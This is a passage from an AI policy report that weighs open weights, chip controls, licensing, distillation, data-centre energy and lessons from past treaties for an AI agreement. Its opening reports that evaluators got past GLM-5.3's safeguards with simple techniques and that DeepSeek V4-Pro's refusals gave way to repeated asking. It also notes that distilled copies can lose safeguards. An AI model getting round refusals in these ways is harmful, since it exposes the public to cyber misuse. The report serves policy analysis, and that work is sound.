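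Z.ai built some safeguards into the model, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if people distrust open ones. But AISI had a similar experience with earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers just asked again a few times.

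Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws, so it matters who gets a powerful model first. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the head start as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

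Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in cyberattacks than in general ability. Epoch AI estimated in May that they were four months behind on average in general ability. In October, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
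| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |

The true gap may be somewhat wider. *How far behind are open models*, a post from May 2026, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. Raschka also points out that companies may reach a score internally well before they release a model that does.

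Restricting access to a model can be useful even if the restriction lasts only a few months. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models were overtaking the debate about restricting such systems. He is right that the restriction could not last, but defenders found many flaws in the meantime, even if finding a flaw is easier than getting everyone to install the fix.

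This suggests a compromise in which developers withhold the weights of models with dangerous abilities for perhaps a year. A clinic would lose little, since it rarely needs the newest model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year.

But a delay helps only if defenders can use the time. Software companies can fix a browser's vulnerabilities in months, but nobody can make people immune to every dangerous pathogen that quickly, so a model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen may be just as dangerous a year later. Developers could try to leave the most dangerous biology out of a model's training, and clinics would lose little, but AISI warns that no current approach guarantees safety. The delay would also have to apply to Chinese developers, who make the best open-weight models.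 A rule that applied only to American companies would hold back Amazon Ergo but leave Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale.

### Chips, licences and copying

Governments can also restrict the chips that developers need. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. The safety argument is that developers have more time to be careful when there are fewer competitors at the frontier, and that rival militaries should not get the chips. But such controls can easily affect countries that are not rivals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip imports for most countries, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

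The controls only partly explain why computing power is so unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The remaining 18% went to all other countries combined, many of which could have bought more chips if they had had the money.

Chip export controls may also encourage companies to release their models' weights, the kind of release that governments can control least. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to release the weights within days, so that other organisations could run the model on their own machines. A company that is short of chips therefore has a commercial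 reason to give its model away. One company's shortage is weak evidence, and the argument holds only if export controls cause such shortages.

Licensing, which Yoshua Bengio proposed to the Security Council, would let a public authority test a frontier model before anyone sells it. It would also tend to protect the companies that already lead. If a licence cost $10 million a year in audits and paperwork, the largest technology companies, which spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, could easily pay, but a university laboratory in Nairobi could not. The conditions matter as much as the price. Requiring licence holders to be able to withdraw a faulty model would in effect ban open weights, because they cannot be recalled once released.

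Companies that sell closed models might welcome that. Dean Ball, who has moved from the White House to OpenAI, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Krywko. Legislators can limit the problem by requiring licences only for the most capable models and paying for the tests from public funds. The ministry's engineers could then adapt a small model to local languages without asking permission.

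Governments are also arguing about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several reasons.

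Distillation worries safety researchers because the copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. It also weakens the case for keeping weights secret, since customers who buy access to a model can train an imitation on its outputs. But distillation also looks like a shortcut to access that poorer countries need. The health ministry might want to distil the foreign model that advises it into a small one that works in clinics without an internet connection. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, and it is unclear whether a free public service would count as one.

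An ethics researcher might add that these companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. An unsafe copy is still unsafe, but the companies' own conduct makes it harder for them to present the dispute as simple theft. Countries without AI companies also have little reason to help enforce a rule that mainly protects someone else's lead.

### Reports, tests and hosted models

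Incident reporting helps both safety and access. If the health adviser's model gives wrong doses in one country, a report lets ministries elsewhere check their own clinics the same day. But as the Firefox experiment shows, an attacker can work backwards from the description of a flaw, so full technical details should go first to the people who can repair it. Somebody then has to decide which governments receive the early version of the report. If only countries with AI companies do, the hospitals with the fewest technicians may be the last to learn about the flaw.

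Testing in more languages also serves both aims, because AI can badly fail speakers of languages such as Tigrinya. Running the tests is cheap: AISI calculated costs of about $6 to $15 per cyber task for two of the stronger models it compared, and a list of medical questions should not cost more. Finding people who know both Tigrinya and medicine is the expensive part. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Funding local testers would make the safety results more accurate and leave skills in the country, the kind of capacity-building the Group of 77 asked for in Geneva. The testers would need steady work, because every new version of a model needs a new test.

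Hosted access is more contentious. The developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model through an interface, or on developer-controlled machines in the customer's country. The developer can then watch for misuse, improve the safeguards and cut off abusers. A ministry gets a far better model than it could build, without buying a data centre.

The objection is that this creates the dependence the panel and the South Centre warned about. A developer that can cut off abusive users can also cut off another country's ministry for paying late, and its own government could order it to cut off that ministry during a dispute between the two countries. The developer also decides whom to trust, as Anthropic did when it chose who could use Mythos Preview.

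A ministry could reduce the risk by insisting on a contract with a fixed price, two years' notice before withdrawal, the right to keep an old version running and access for its own auditors. These terms would protect it much less if the developer's government forbade the developer to honour them. It might be safer to use the hosted model for difficult cases and keep an older open-weight model ready on local machines. If the ministry then lost access to the hosted model, it would still have a service, though a worse one. This is another reason to allow open weights for models that are useful in a clinic but not especially dangerous.

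### Who gets the computing power, and who pays for it

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. In 2025 they used 485 terawatt-hours, or about 1.7%. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that consumption at AI-focused data centres rose 50% that year. The agency expected all data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, and a newer projection in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) is roughly 1,000.

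The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, twice as much as now but still only about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity supply.

Whether wider access conflicts with limits on energy use depends on what people use AI for. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every ordinary internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. A text-based health adviser for every clinic would therefore add very little to energy use. But video generation and work by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. If every search were replaced by a task that needed a hundred times as much energy as a simple text query, the total could approach 400 terawatt-hours a year, most of what all data centres used in 2025.

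Giving every country outside the United States and China as much AI computing power per head as the United States has would take about 19 times the American total, which the world's grids could not supply any time soon. Doubling the computing power those countries have now looks feasible. Together they have about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, so this would raise the world total by about 10%. AI's electricity use would probably rise by a similar share, which is less than three months' growth at the 2025 rate. Most of the growth comes from countries that already have the most computing power. In the IEA's 2025 projection, the United States alone could account for nearly half of the increase in data centres' electricity demand to 2030.

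Wider access to AI could also save energy. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, nearly four times the energy it expects data centres to use as electricity in 2030. But energy companies told the agency that a shortage of digital skills was their biggest obstacle to using AI. Training engineers in poorer countries would therefore help both access and sustainability, provided that the engineers use AI to cut waste and their employers don't use the savings to produce more.

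The places that host data centres bear the heaviest burden. In Ireland, data centres used 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban homes combined. The independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid in parts of 13 American states, estimated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough power-station capacity for the year from June 2025. Households pay part of that through their bills, whether or not they use AI.

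Data centres can raise or lower electricity bills. The IEA explains that a large, steady customer can lower prices where there is spare electricity, because fixed costs are spread over more sales. Prices tend to rise where supply is tight and the data centre needs new power stations or lines. Governments also decide whether to charge the data centre for the connection it needs or spread the cost over all customers.

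Water is harder to buy from elsewhere. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, and the city went to court to keep the figure from a newspaper before releasing it. In 2023, when drought had turned Montevideo's tap water salty, Uruguayans protested against a planned Google data centre that would have used 7.6 million litres of water a day. Google changed the design to use air cooling, which saves water but usually needs more electricity, so even two sustainability goals can work against each other.

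A government that wants computing power within its borders should worry that a foreign company could build a data centre there, use the local grid and water, and run it entirely for customers abroad. The country would bear the environmental harm without gaining any access to the computing power. The government could ask for a reserved share of the machines in return for the land and electricity, but it would be competing with every other country that wants the investment.

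### Would a cap on training save energy?

Some people hope that a limit on the largest training runs would serve both safety and the environment. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the figure above which Biden's executive order required companies to report. The energy such a run needs depends on how much work the chips do per joule. Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, averages 40% of that in practice, and draws 1,400 watts with its share of the server and cooling. It does about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, so the run needs:

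10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ joules ≈ 93 gigawatt-hours

A terawatt-hour is a thousand gigawatt-hours, so this is 0.02% of the 415 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2024. The calculation needs updating because chips have improved and the largest runs have grown. The table assumes that efficiency has doubled, and it shows results for several run sizes because companies rarely publish the actual size.

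| Operations in the run | Operations per joule | Energy | Share of all data-centre electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 3 × 10¹¹ | 93 gigawatt-hours | 0.02% of the 2024 total |
| 10²⁶ | 6 × 10¹¹ | 46 gigawatt-hours | 0.01% of the 2025 total |
| 10²⁷ | 6 × 10¹¹ | 463 gigawatt-hours | 0.1% of the 2025 total |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10¹¹ | 2,315 gigawatt-hours | 0.5% of the 2025 total |

The biggest run in the table would occupy a one-gigawatt data centre for 96 days. Ten such runs in a year would use about 5% of all data-centre electricity, which is no longer trivial. That share will rise if runs keep growing faster than chips improve.

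But a cap would not save that 5%. A company barred from doing one run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations still owns the chips, and it can use them to do fifty runs of 10²⁶ operations with the same electricity, or to answer customers' questions. Electricity use depends on how many chips are running, whatever they are doing. In the longer term, investors might buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for giant runs, but customer demand alone could well keep the data centres full.

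The benefit for safety is uncertain too. A cap would slow companies that rely on ever larger training runs and make their next models easier to predict. But developers learn to use computation more efficiently, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models each year. Lowering the limit regularly would help, but it would also restrict universities and newer companies that had been well below it.

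Better efficiency does not solve the energy problem either. The energy AI needs for a given task has fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, according to the IEA, but total consumption has risen because people use AI more and for heavier work. Cheaper models help poor ministries, but also attackers. AISI estimated that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

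A cap on AI data centres' total electricity use would save energy and slow frontier development. It would also make computing power scarcer and more expensive, and the richest companies would outbid everyone else for it. Governments would have to reserve some computing power for hospitals, universities and poorer countries, or combine the cap with a benefit-sharing scheme.

A more acceptable first step would be to make companies report how much electricity and computing power each large data centre uses. The IEA wants more systematic disclosure to improve its forecasts, and people who live nearby could use the figures when they negotiate over water and bills. Inspectors checking a limit on AI would need much of the same information. They could verify some of it from outside, since the IEA already tracks the construction of AI data centres by satellite. They could learn less from the unusual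 swings in AI servers' power demand, which exceed half the servers' rated capacity within a second. Operators are installing batteries to smooth out these swings, which also do not show whether a company is training a model or just running one.

The table's entries are judgements, and several would change with the details of the rule. Reporting and testing do well partly because they do not stop anyone from building anything.

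| Measure | Catastrophic risk | Access | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release of frontier weights | Hurts: nobody can undo it | Helps | Mixed: less duplicated training, more use |
| Release of weights after a delay | Helps where defenders can fix the flaws | Small loss | Little effect |
| Hosted access without weights | Helps | Helps now, but creates dependence | Depends on where the data centre is |
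| Export controls on chips | May help, but may encourage open release | Hurts | Little effect |
| Licensing of frontier models | Helps | Hurts newcomers unless the public pays for tests | Little effect |
| Limits on distillation | Helps slow unsafe copies | Hurts local developers | Little effect |
| Incident reporting | Helps | Helps if every country gets the reports | Little effect |
| Testing in more languages | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
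| Cap on the largest training runs | May help for a time | Little effect at first | Little effect |
| Cap on AI's total electricity use | Helps slow development | Hurts unless governments reserve a share | Helps |
| Reporting of data centres' electricity and computing power | Helps inspectors | Little effect | Helps |
| Charging data centres for new power lines and stations | Little effect | Makes AI dearer but protects household bills | Helps |

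## Earlier treaties that joined restraint with fairness, 1968 to 2026

Most measures that would make AI safer place a burden on someone, and governments that bear it will want something in return. Governments have made similar bargains before, over nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, the climate and pandemics. The ozone treaty worked very well and the nuclear one fairly well, while the climate treaties have disappointed almost everyone. The pandemic treaty, which most closely resembles a deal on AI, has not yet taken effect.

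### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (official text from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA) opened for signature in 1968. Its preamble begins with the devastation that a nuclear war would bring. Five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may have nuclear weapons for the time being because they had tested one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any.

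In return, according to the reference entry *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the nuclear powers promised to help the other members develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes (Article IV) and to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament (Article VI).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides much of the help with peaceful nuclear technology, such as radiotherapy equipment, using voluntary contributions of roughly €100 million a year. Its inspectors also check that members without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. The treaty does not provide for similar checks on whether the nuclear powers are disarming.

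The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and all have nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now. The treaty is not the only reason, since American promises of protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build their own weapons.

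The grievance concerns Article VI, which sets no deadline for disarmament and no target number of weapons. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but mostly through separate deals between Washington and Moscow, the last of which expired in February 2026. Members without nuclear weapons also lost some leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the NPT indefinitely and so could no longer threaten not to renew it.

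In May 2026 the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed text for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, reported that the five nuclear powers, who disagreed about almost everything else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) lists what was removed, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. A reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons was also removed.

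The immediate cause of the failure was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme, so the conference might have failed even if the nuclear powers had been more generous. Hardly any country has left the NPT over the broken promise. Members without weapons still benefit when their neighbours don't have any, which probably explains why the treaty has lasted more than fifty years with half of its bargain poorly kept.

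The treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology carries a risk, because some of the same equipment and skills can produce a bomb. India, which was outside the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argued that such programmes make a country easier to watch and give it more to lose from sanctions. Both could be right if civilian help makes it easier to build a bomb but also makes the attempt easier to detect.

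Nuclear fuel is easier to inspect than AI models would be. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a weapon needs about 90%, and an instrument can measure the difference. No comparable measurement separates a model that advises nurses from one that helps someone grow a pathogen, and the same model may do both. A government that supplies uranium also knows how much it has supplied, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them.

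The NPT also put most of the restraint on countries that lacked the technology, whereas the most urgent restraint on AI would fall on the United States and China, which lead in developing it. Article VI of the NPT is roughly a promise by the leading countries to hold back, and it is the part of the treaty that has worked worst.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1985 governments adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. Two years later, in Montreal, they agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases, used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light.

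Rich countries had used most of the CFCs, but China and India were beginning to make refrigerators for enormous populations and could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. This gave them a strong bargaining position. The protocol allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year to delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India still stayed out. They joined after rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a Multilateral Fund.

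The fund pays the extra cost of switching to other substances, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. Rich countries contribute according to the scale that sets their UN dues. They provided $240 million for the first three years and have since paid in more than $4 billion. The budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. Seven developing and seven developed countries run the fund, and if they have to vote, a decision needs a majority in each group, so the developed countries cannot outvote the developing ones.

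Members also stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the protocol, and later stopped buying products that contained them. A country that wanted to export refrigerators would lose customers by staying out, and would lose more as other countries joined. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this threat did much to make the treaty work. Members lost little trade by using it, because almost every country joined.

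Every UN member state now belongs to the protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. Scientists projected in a 2022 assessment that the ozone layer would recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. Governments report their production and trade each year, and scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers noticed that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

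The Montreal Protocol was negotiated under unusually favorable conditions. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and they could develop and sell substitutes. The United States also had good reason to act even if other countries didn't. In 2007 Cass Sunstein, whose work on incompletely theorized agreements Stix and Maas later borrowed, cited official American estimates that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

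Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, but it has no substitute. A CFC-free refrigerator still kept food cold, whereas a company that gives up a more capable model gives up the product it wanted to sell. Researchers might one day find ways to build equally useful systems without the dangerous abilities, which would make the comparison with Montreal much closer. Air sampling can detect CFCs, but AI has no equivalent test. A secret training run leaves some traces, such as chip purchases and electricity use, but they don't show what the model can do.

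### The climate treaties

Governments tried the same sequence for the climate, starting with a framework convention in 1992. Lian (2026), in *Operationalizing the CBDR-RC principle in the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, traces the idea of fairness behind it, "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every country must help protect the climate, but those that have emitted more and can afford more should do more. Lian describes this as developed countries admitting their historical responsibility, but the United States put on record in 1992 that it accepted no liability.

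In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, negotiators applied the principle by setting binding targets only for industrialised countries. These targets came to an average emissions cut of about 5% from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty on such terms, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it and then withdrew. The countries that stayed in met their targets overall, partly because heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990. China, which had no target, became the largest emitter, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

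Kyoto also let rich countries earn credits by paying for emissions cuts in poorer ones. Some of the money went to chemical plants for destroying a powerful greenhouse gas, a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth so much that some plants appear to have made more of the refrigerant just to destroy more of the gas. Any plan to pay countries or companies for restraint in AI would have to avoid giving them a reason to create the danger first.

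Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and submits a new one every five years. A committee reviews compliance but cannot punish anyone. Almost every country joined, and the pledges have done some good. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century if governments keep their pledges, compared with more than 3°C before Paris. Under the policies in place, it projected 2.8°C. Both projections exceed the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C.

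Finance has followed a similar pattern. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide poorer ones with $100 billion a year by 2020. They reached that figure two years late, by the OECD's count, and most of the public money came as loans. In 2024 they agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, although developing countries had asked for more than $1 trillion. Neither promise required each rich country to pay a fixed share, whereas the Multilateral Fund does. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and no other member has restricted trade with it as a result.

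An agreement on AI would need fewer countries than one on climate, because almost everyone burns fuel but only a few companies build frontier models. But climate harm builds up slowly, so governments have had more than thirty years to improve the climate treaties. For AI's accumulative risks, such as gradual damage to public trust, a weak treaty that improves later might be good enough. It would be a poor defence against what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, which people would have no chance to learn from.

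### The Pandemic Agreement

Countries disagreed again about differentiated responsibilities when they negotiated a pandemic treaty. According to Lian, developing countries wanted the principle in the treaty's binding text, but several rich countries replied that it came from climate law and did not apply to health. The final text refers to equity instead.

The dispute arose from unequal access to Covid-19 vaccines. By mid-2021 less than 2% of Africa's population had received a dose, although laboratories in South Africa and Nigeria had been among the first to sequence the virus and publish the results, according to *Africa’s Critical Role in Shaping and Implementing the Pandemic Agreement’s PABS Annex*. Poorer countries had complained about this before. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* describes how Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the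 World Health Organization (WHO) in 2006 because it had no assurance of getting the vaccines that companies made from them. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a framework for sharing both samples and vaccines, but only for pandemic influenza.

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, medicines and tests they are producing against it. They donate at least half of this share and reserve the rest for WHO at affordable prices. *Implementation of the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Jon, 2025) gives the example of 10 billion doses of a vaccine, from which WHO would get about 2 billion, half of them free.

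The rest of the agreement is much weaker. Governments promise to promote the transfer of technology "as mutually agreed" and to work towards more funding, without naming a sum. The body that will review their compliance can only make non-binding recommendations. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that negotiators settled the manufacturers' fixed share of production before technology transfer, which they were still arguing about after more than 24 hours of continuous talks on the final day.

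Governments had agreed on the percentages but not on the rules for applying them. They still had to decide which pathogens and data the system covers, which users must sign a contract, and when. By leaving these questions to an annex, they kept what they had agreed in more than three years of talks.

They also protected the exchange. No country can sign the agreement until the annex is adopted, and every part of the sharing system has to start at the same time, so rich countries cannot collect the samples first and discuss the vaccines later. Under the NPT, by contrast, members without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections without waiting for disarmament. This protection also delays the less disputed parts of the Pandemic Agreement, such as better surveillance of animal diseases. Even after the annex is adopted, sixty countries or regional organisations must ratify the agreement before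 it takes effect.

Governments missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two designs they have discussed since July. The African countries propose that each country or region keep control of its samples and raw data, and that users accept binding terms before getting access. The European Union (EU) would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with access that varies by user. The EU worries that strict contracts at the earliest stage of research would slow scientists down and encourage them to avoid the system.

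The two sides distrust each other for understandable reasons. At the ninth round of talks in November, Pakistan's delegate said, "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The co-chairs reported considerable progress after that round, but still no agreement (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*). Negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March, and aim to finish by May 2027.

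The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) recommends that countries' duties begin only when a minimum number of manufacturers have joined. This would stop countries from giving samples to a system with hardly any vaccines. But Jon points out that the United States, home to Eli Lilly, Pfizer and other leading companies, is not taking part, and that eleven countries abstained in 2025, including Italy, Israel and Russia. A high threshold might therefore prevent the system from ever starting.

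Public Citizen reports that at least eleven African countries have also signed bilateral agreements to share samples with the United States, alongside agreements on health funding. In most of the seven texts the group examined, the United States promises only to give the partner country priority for resulting products once American needs are met. It may also pass samples to companies that have made no promise to WHO. Health Policy Watch's *Africa is Stuck Between Global Pathogen-Sharing Talks and Conflicting US Bilateral Agreements* quotes a clause under which joining a multilateral system "shall not prejudice" a country's duties to the United States.

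WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he was not worried about such deals (Reuters, *WHO chief 'not worried' about US bilateral deals affecting pandemic treaty*, 2025). He may be right that a country can legally sign one and also join the treaty. But the deals weaken the African countries' bargaining position, because a company might get through Washington what it would otherwise have to pay WHO for. It is hard to blame the governments that signed. *America First, Africa Last* (Sekalala, Lake and colleagues, 2026) puts Uganda's health agreement at $2.3 billion, while the annex does not yet offer Uganda anything. Kenya and Tanzania reportedly took the health funding without agreeing to share samples, so a determined government has some room to refuse.

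In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, James Love (2026) doubts that samples give poorer countries much power. He argues that a manufacturer can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, and that proving which sample a vaccine came from may be impractical. He proposes that governments enforce benefit sharing when they authorise and buy the products, since a company can't avoid the regulator. This seems to offer more leverage, but mostly to countries with large markets, so poorer countries would still depend on rich ones to use it for them.

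Both problems would arise with AI. The foreign company that built the health adviser might want records of the adviser's failures in local languages, which the ministry could trade for better access. But if the company hosts the model, it probably has those records already. And while the ministry was negotiating through the UN, the American or Chinese government could offer it a cheaper model directly, as the Americans began to do in New Delhi.

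AI access is also harder to count than vaccine doses, because a promise to give WHO's members "20% of AI" could mean computing time, an old model or a discount that ends next year. Every government has something the others may need in a pandemic, since a dangerous new virus can appear in any country, but a dangerous new AI model will most likely appear in the United States or China.

### When the exchange held

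The table compares the treaties on five features that seem to have mattered.

| | Nuclear | Ozone | Climate | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer countries could withhold something valuable | Yes: their promise not to build weapons | Yes: limits on their future CFC use | Yes: limits on their future emissions | Partly: samples, which companies may get elsewhere |
| Definite help came along with the duties | Technology did, disarmament did not | Yes | Late and disputed | Planned, but not in force |
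| Staying out was costly | Sometimes | Yes | No | Not for the United States so far |
| Others could check compliance | Only for members without weapons | Yes | Mostly for emissions, less for finance | Undecided |
| The help did not add to the danger | No | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

The ozone treaty has the best answers and the best results. But it also had cheap substitutes for the chemicals it restricted and the support of a powerful country that wanted it anyway, and four cases are too few to show which feature contributed most to its success. The substitutes may have mattered more than anything in the table. If so, a generous fund and strict trade rules would not be enough to make the leading AI powers accept limits they regard as expensive.

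The nuclear case suggests that an exchange can survive without all five features, as long as each member gains from the others' restraint. Governments without AI companies would also gain if restraint prevented an engineered pandemic or an attack on their power grids. But they would gain whether or not they joined, and the countries that would have to exercise restraint have little to fear if these governments refuse. The most useful things they could offer are probably electricity and land for data centres, minerals for chips, and customers, but countries compete with one another to offer these. They would therefore have to bargain as a group, and the American health deals show how easily an outsider can deal with the members one at a time.

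Help also needs to be definite because a country can't easily take back inspections it has accepted or samples it has shared, so it needs to receive the promised help at the same time. The Multilateral Fund had a budget, a scale of contributions and a rule about what it would pay for. The $100 billion climate promise set a total but not each country's share, and Article VI of the NPT specified neither. An offer of AI access would need to be at least as specific as the fund, for instance by stating the hours of computing power, the models and the number of years.

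Each of these treaties began with two aims rather than three, limiting one danger and meeting one idea of fairness. Members of the Montreal Protocol later found that they had neglected the climate. Many of the gases that replaced CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, although they did not deplete the ozone layer. In 2016, 29 years after the original deal, members amended the protocol to cut those gases as well. They again gave poorer countries more time and used the same fund to pay for the change.

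## Designs for an AI agreement: one treaty, a framework, or several

Most proposals for an AI treaty deal with only one of the three aims, usually catastrophic risk. The few that add fair access leave its terms to later negotiations, and none of the main ones would limit the energy or water that AI uses.

### Treaties about danger alone

The strictest design is the complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The treaty's members would promise not to build superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

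Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence, so the draft limits the number of operations in a run.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the upper limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

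To stop secret training, members would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored building. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need two years to reach the forbidden level:

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 years

That margin would not last, because better methods have cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third of the previous year's level each year. If this continued, sixteen hidden chips could train an equally capable model in 81 days after two years, and in 9 days after four. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider practical because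 only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. These checks would weaken as AI systems do more of the research.

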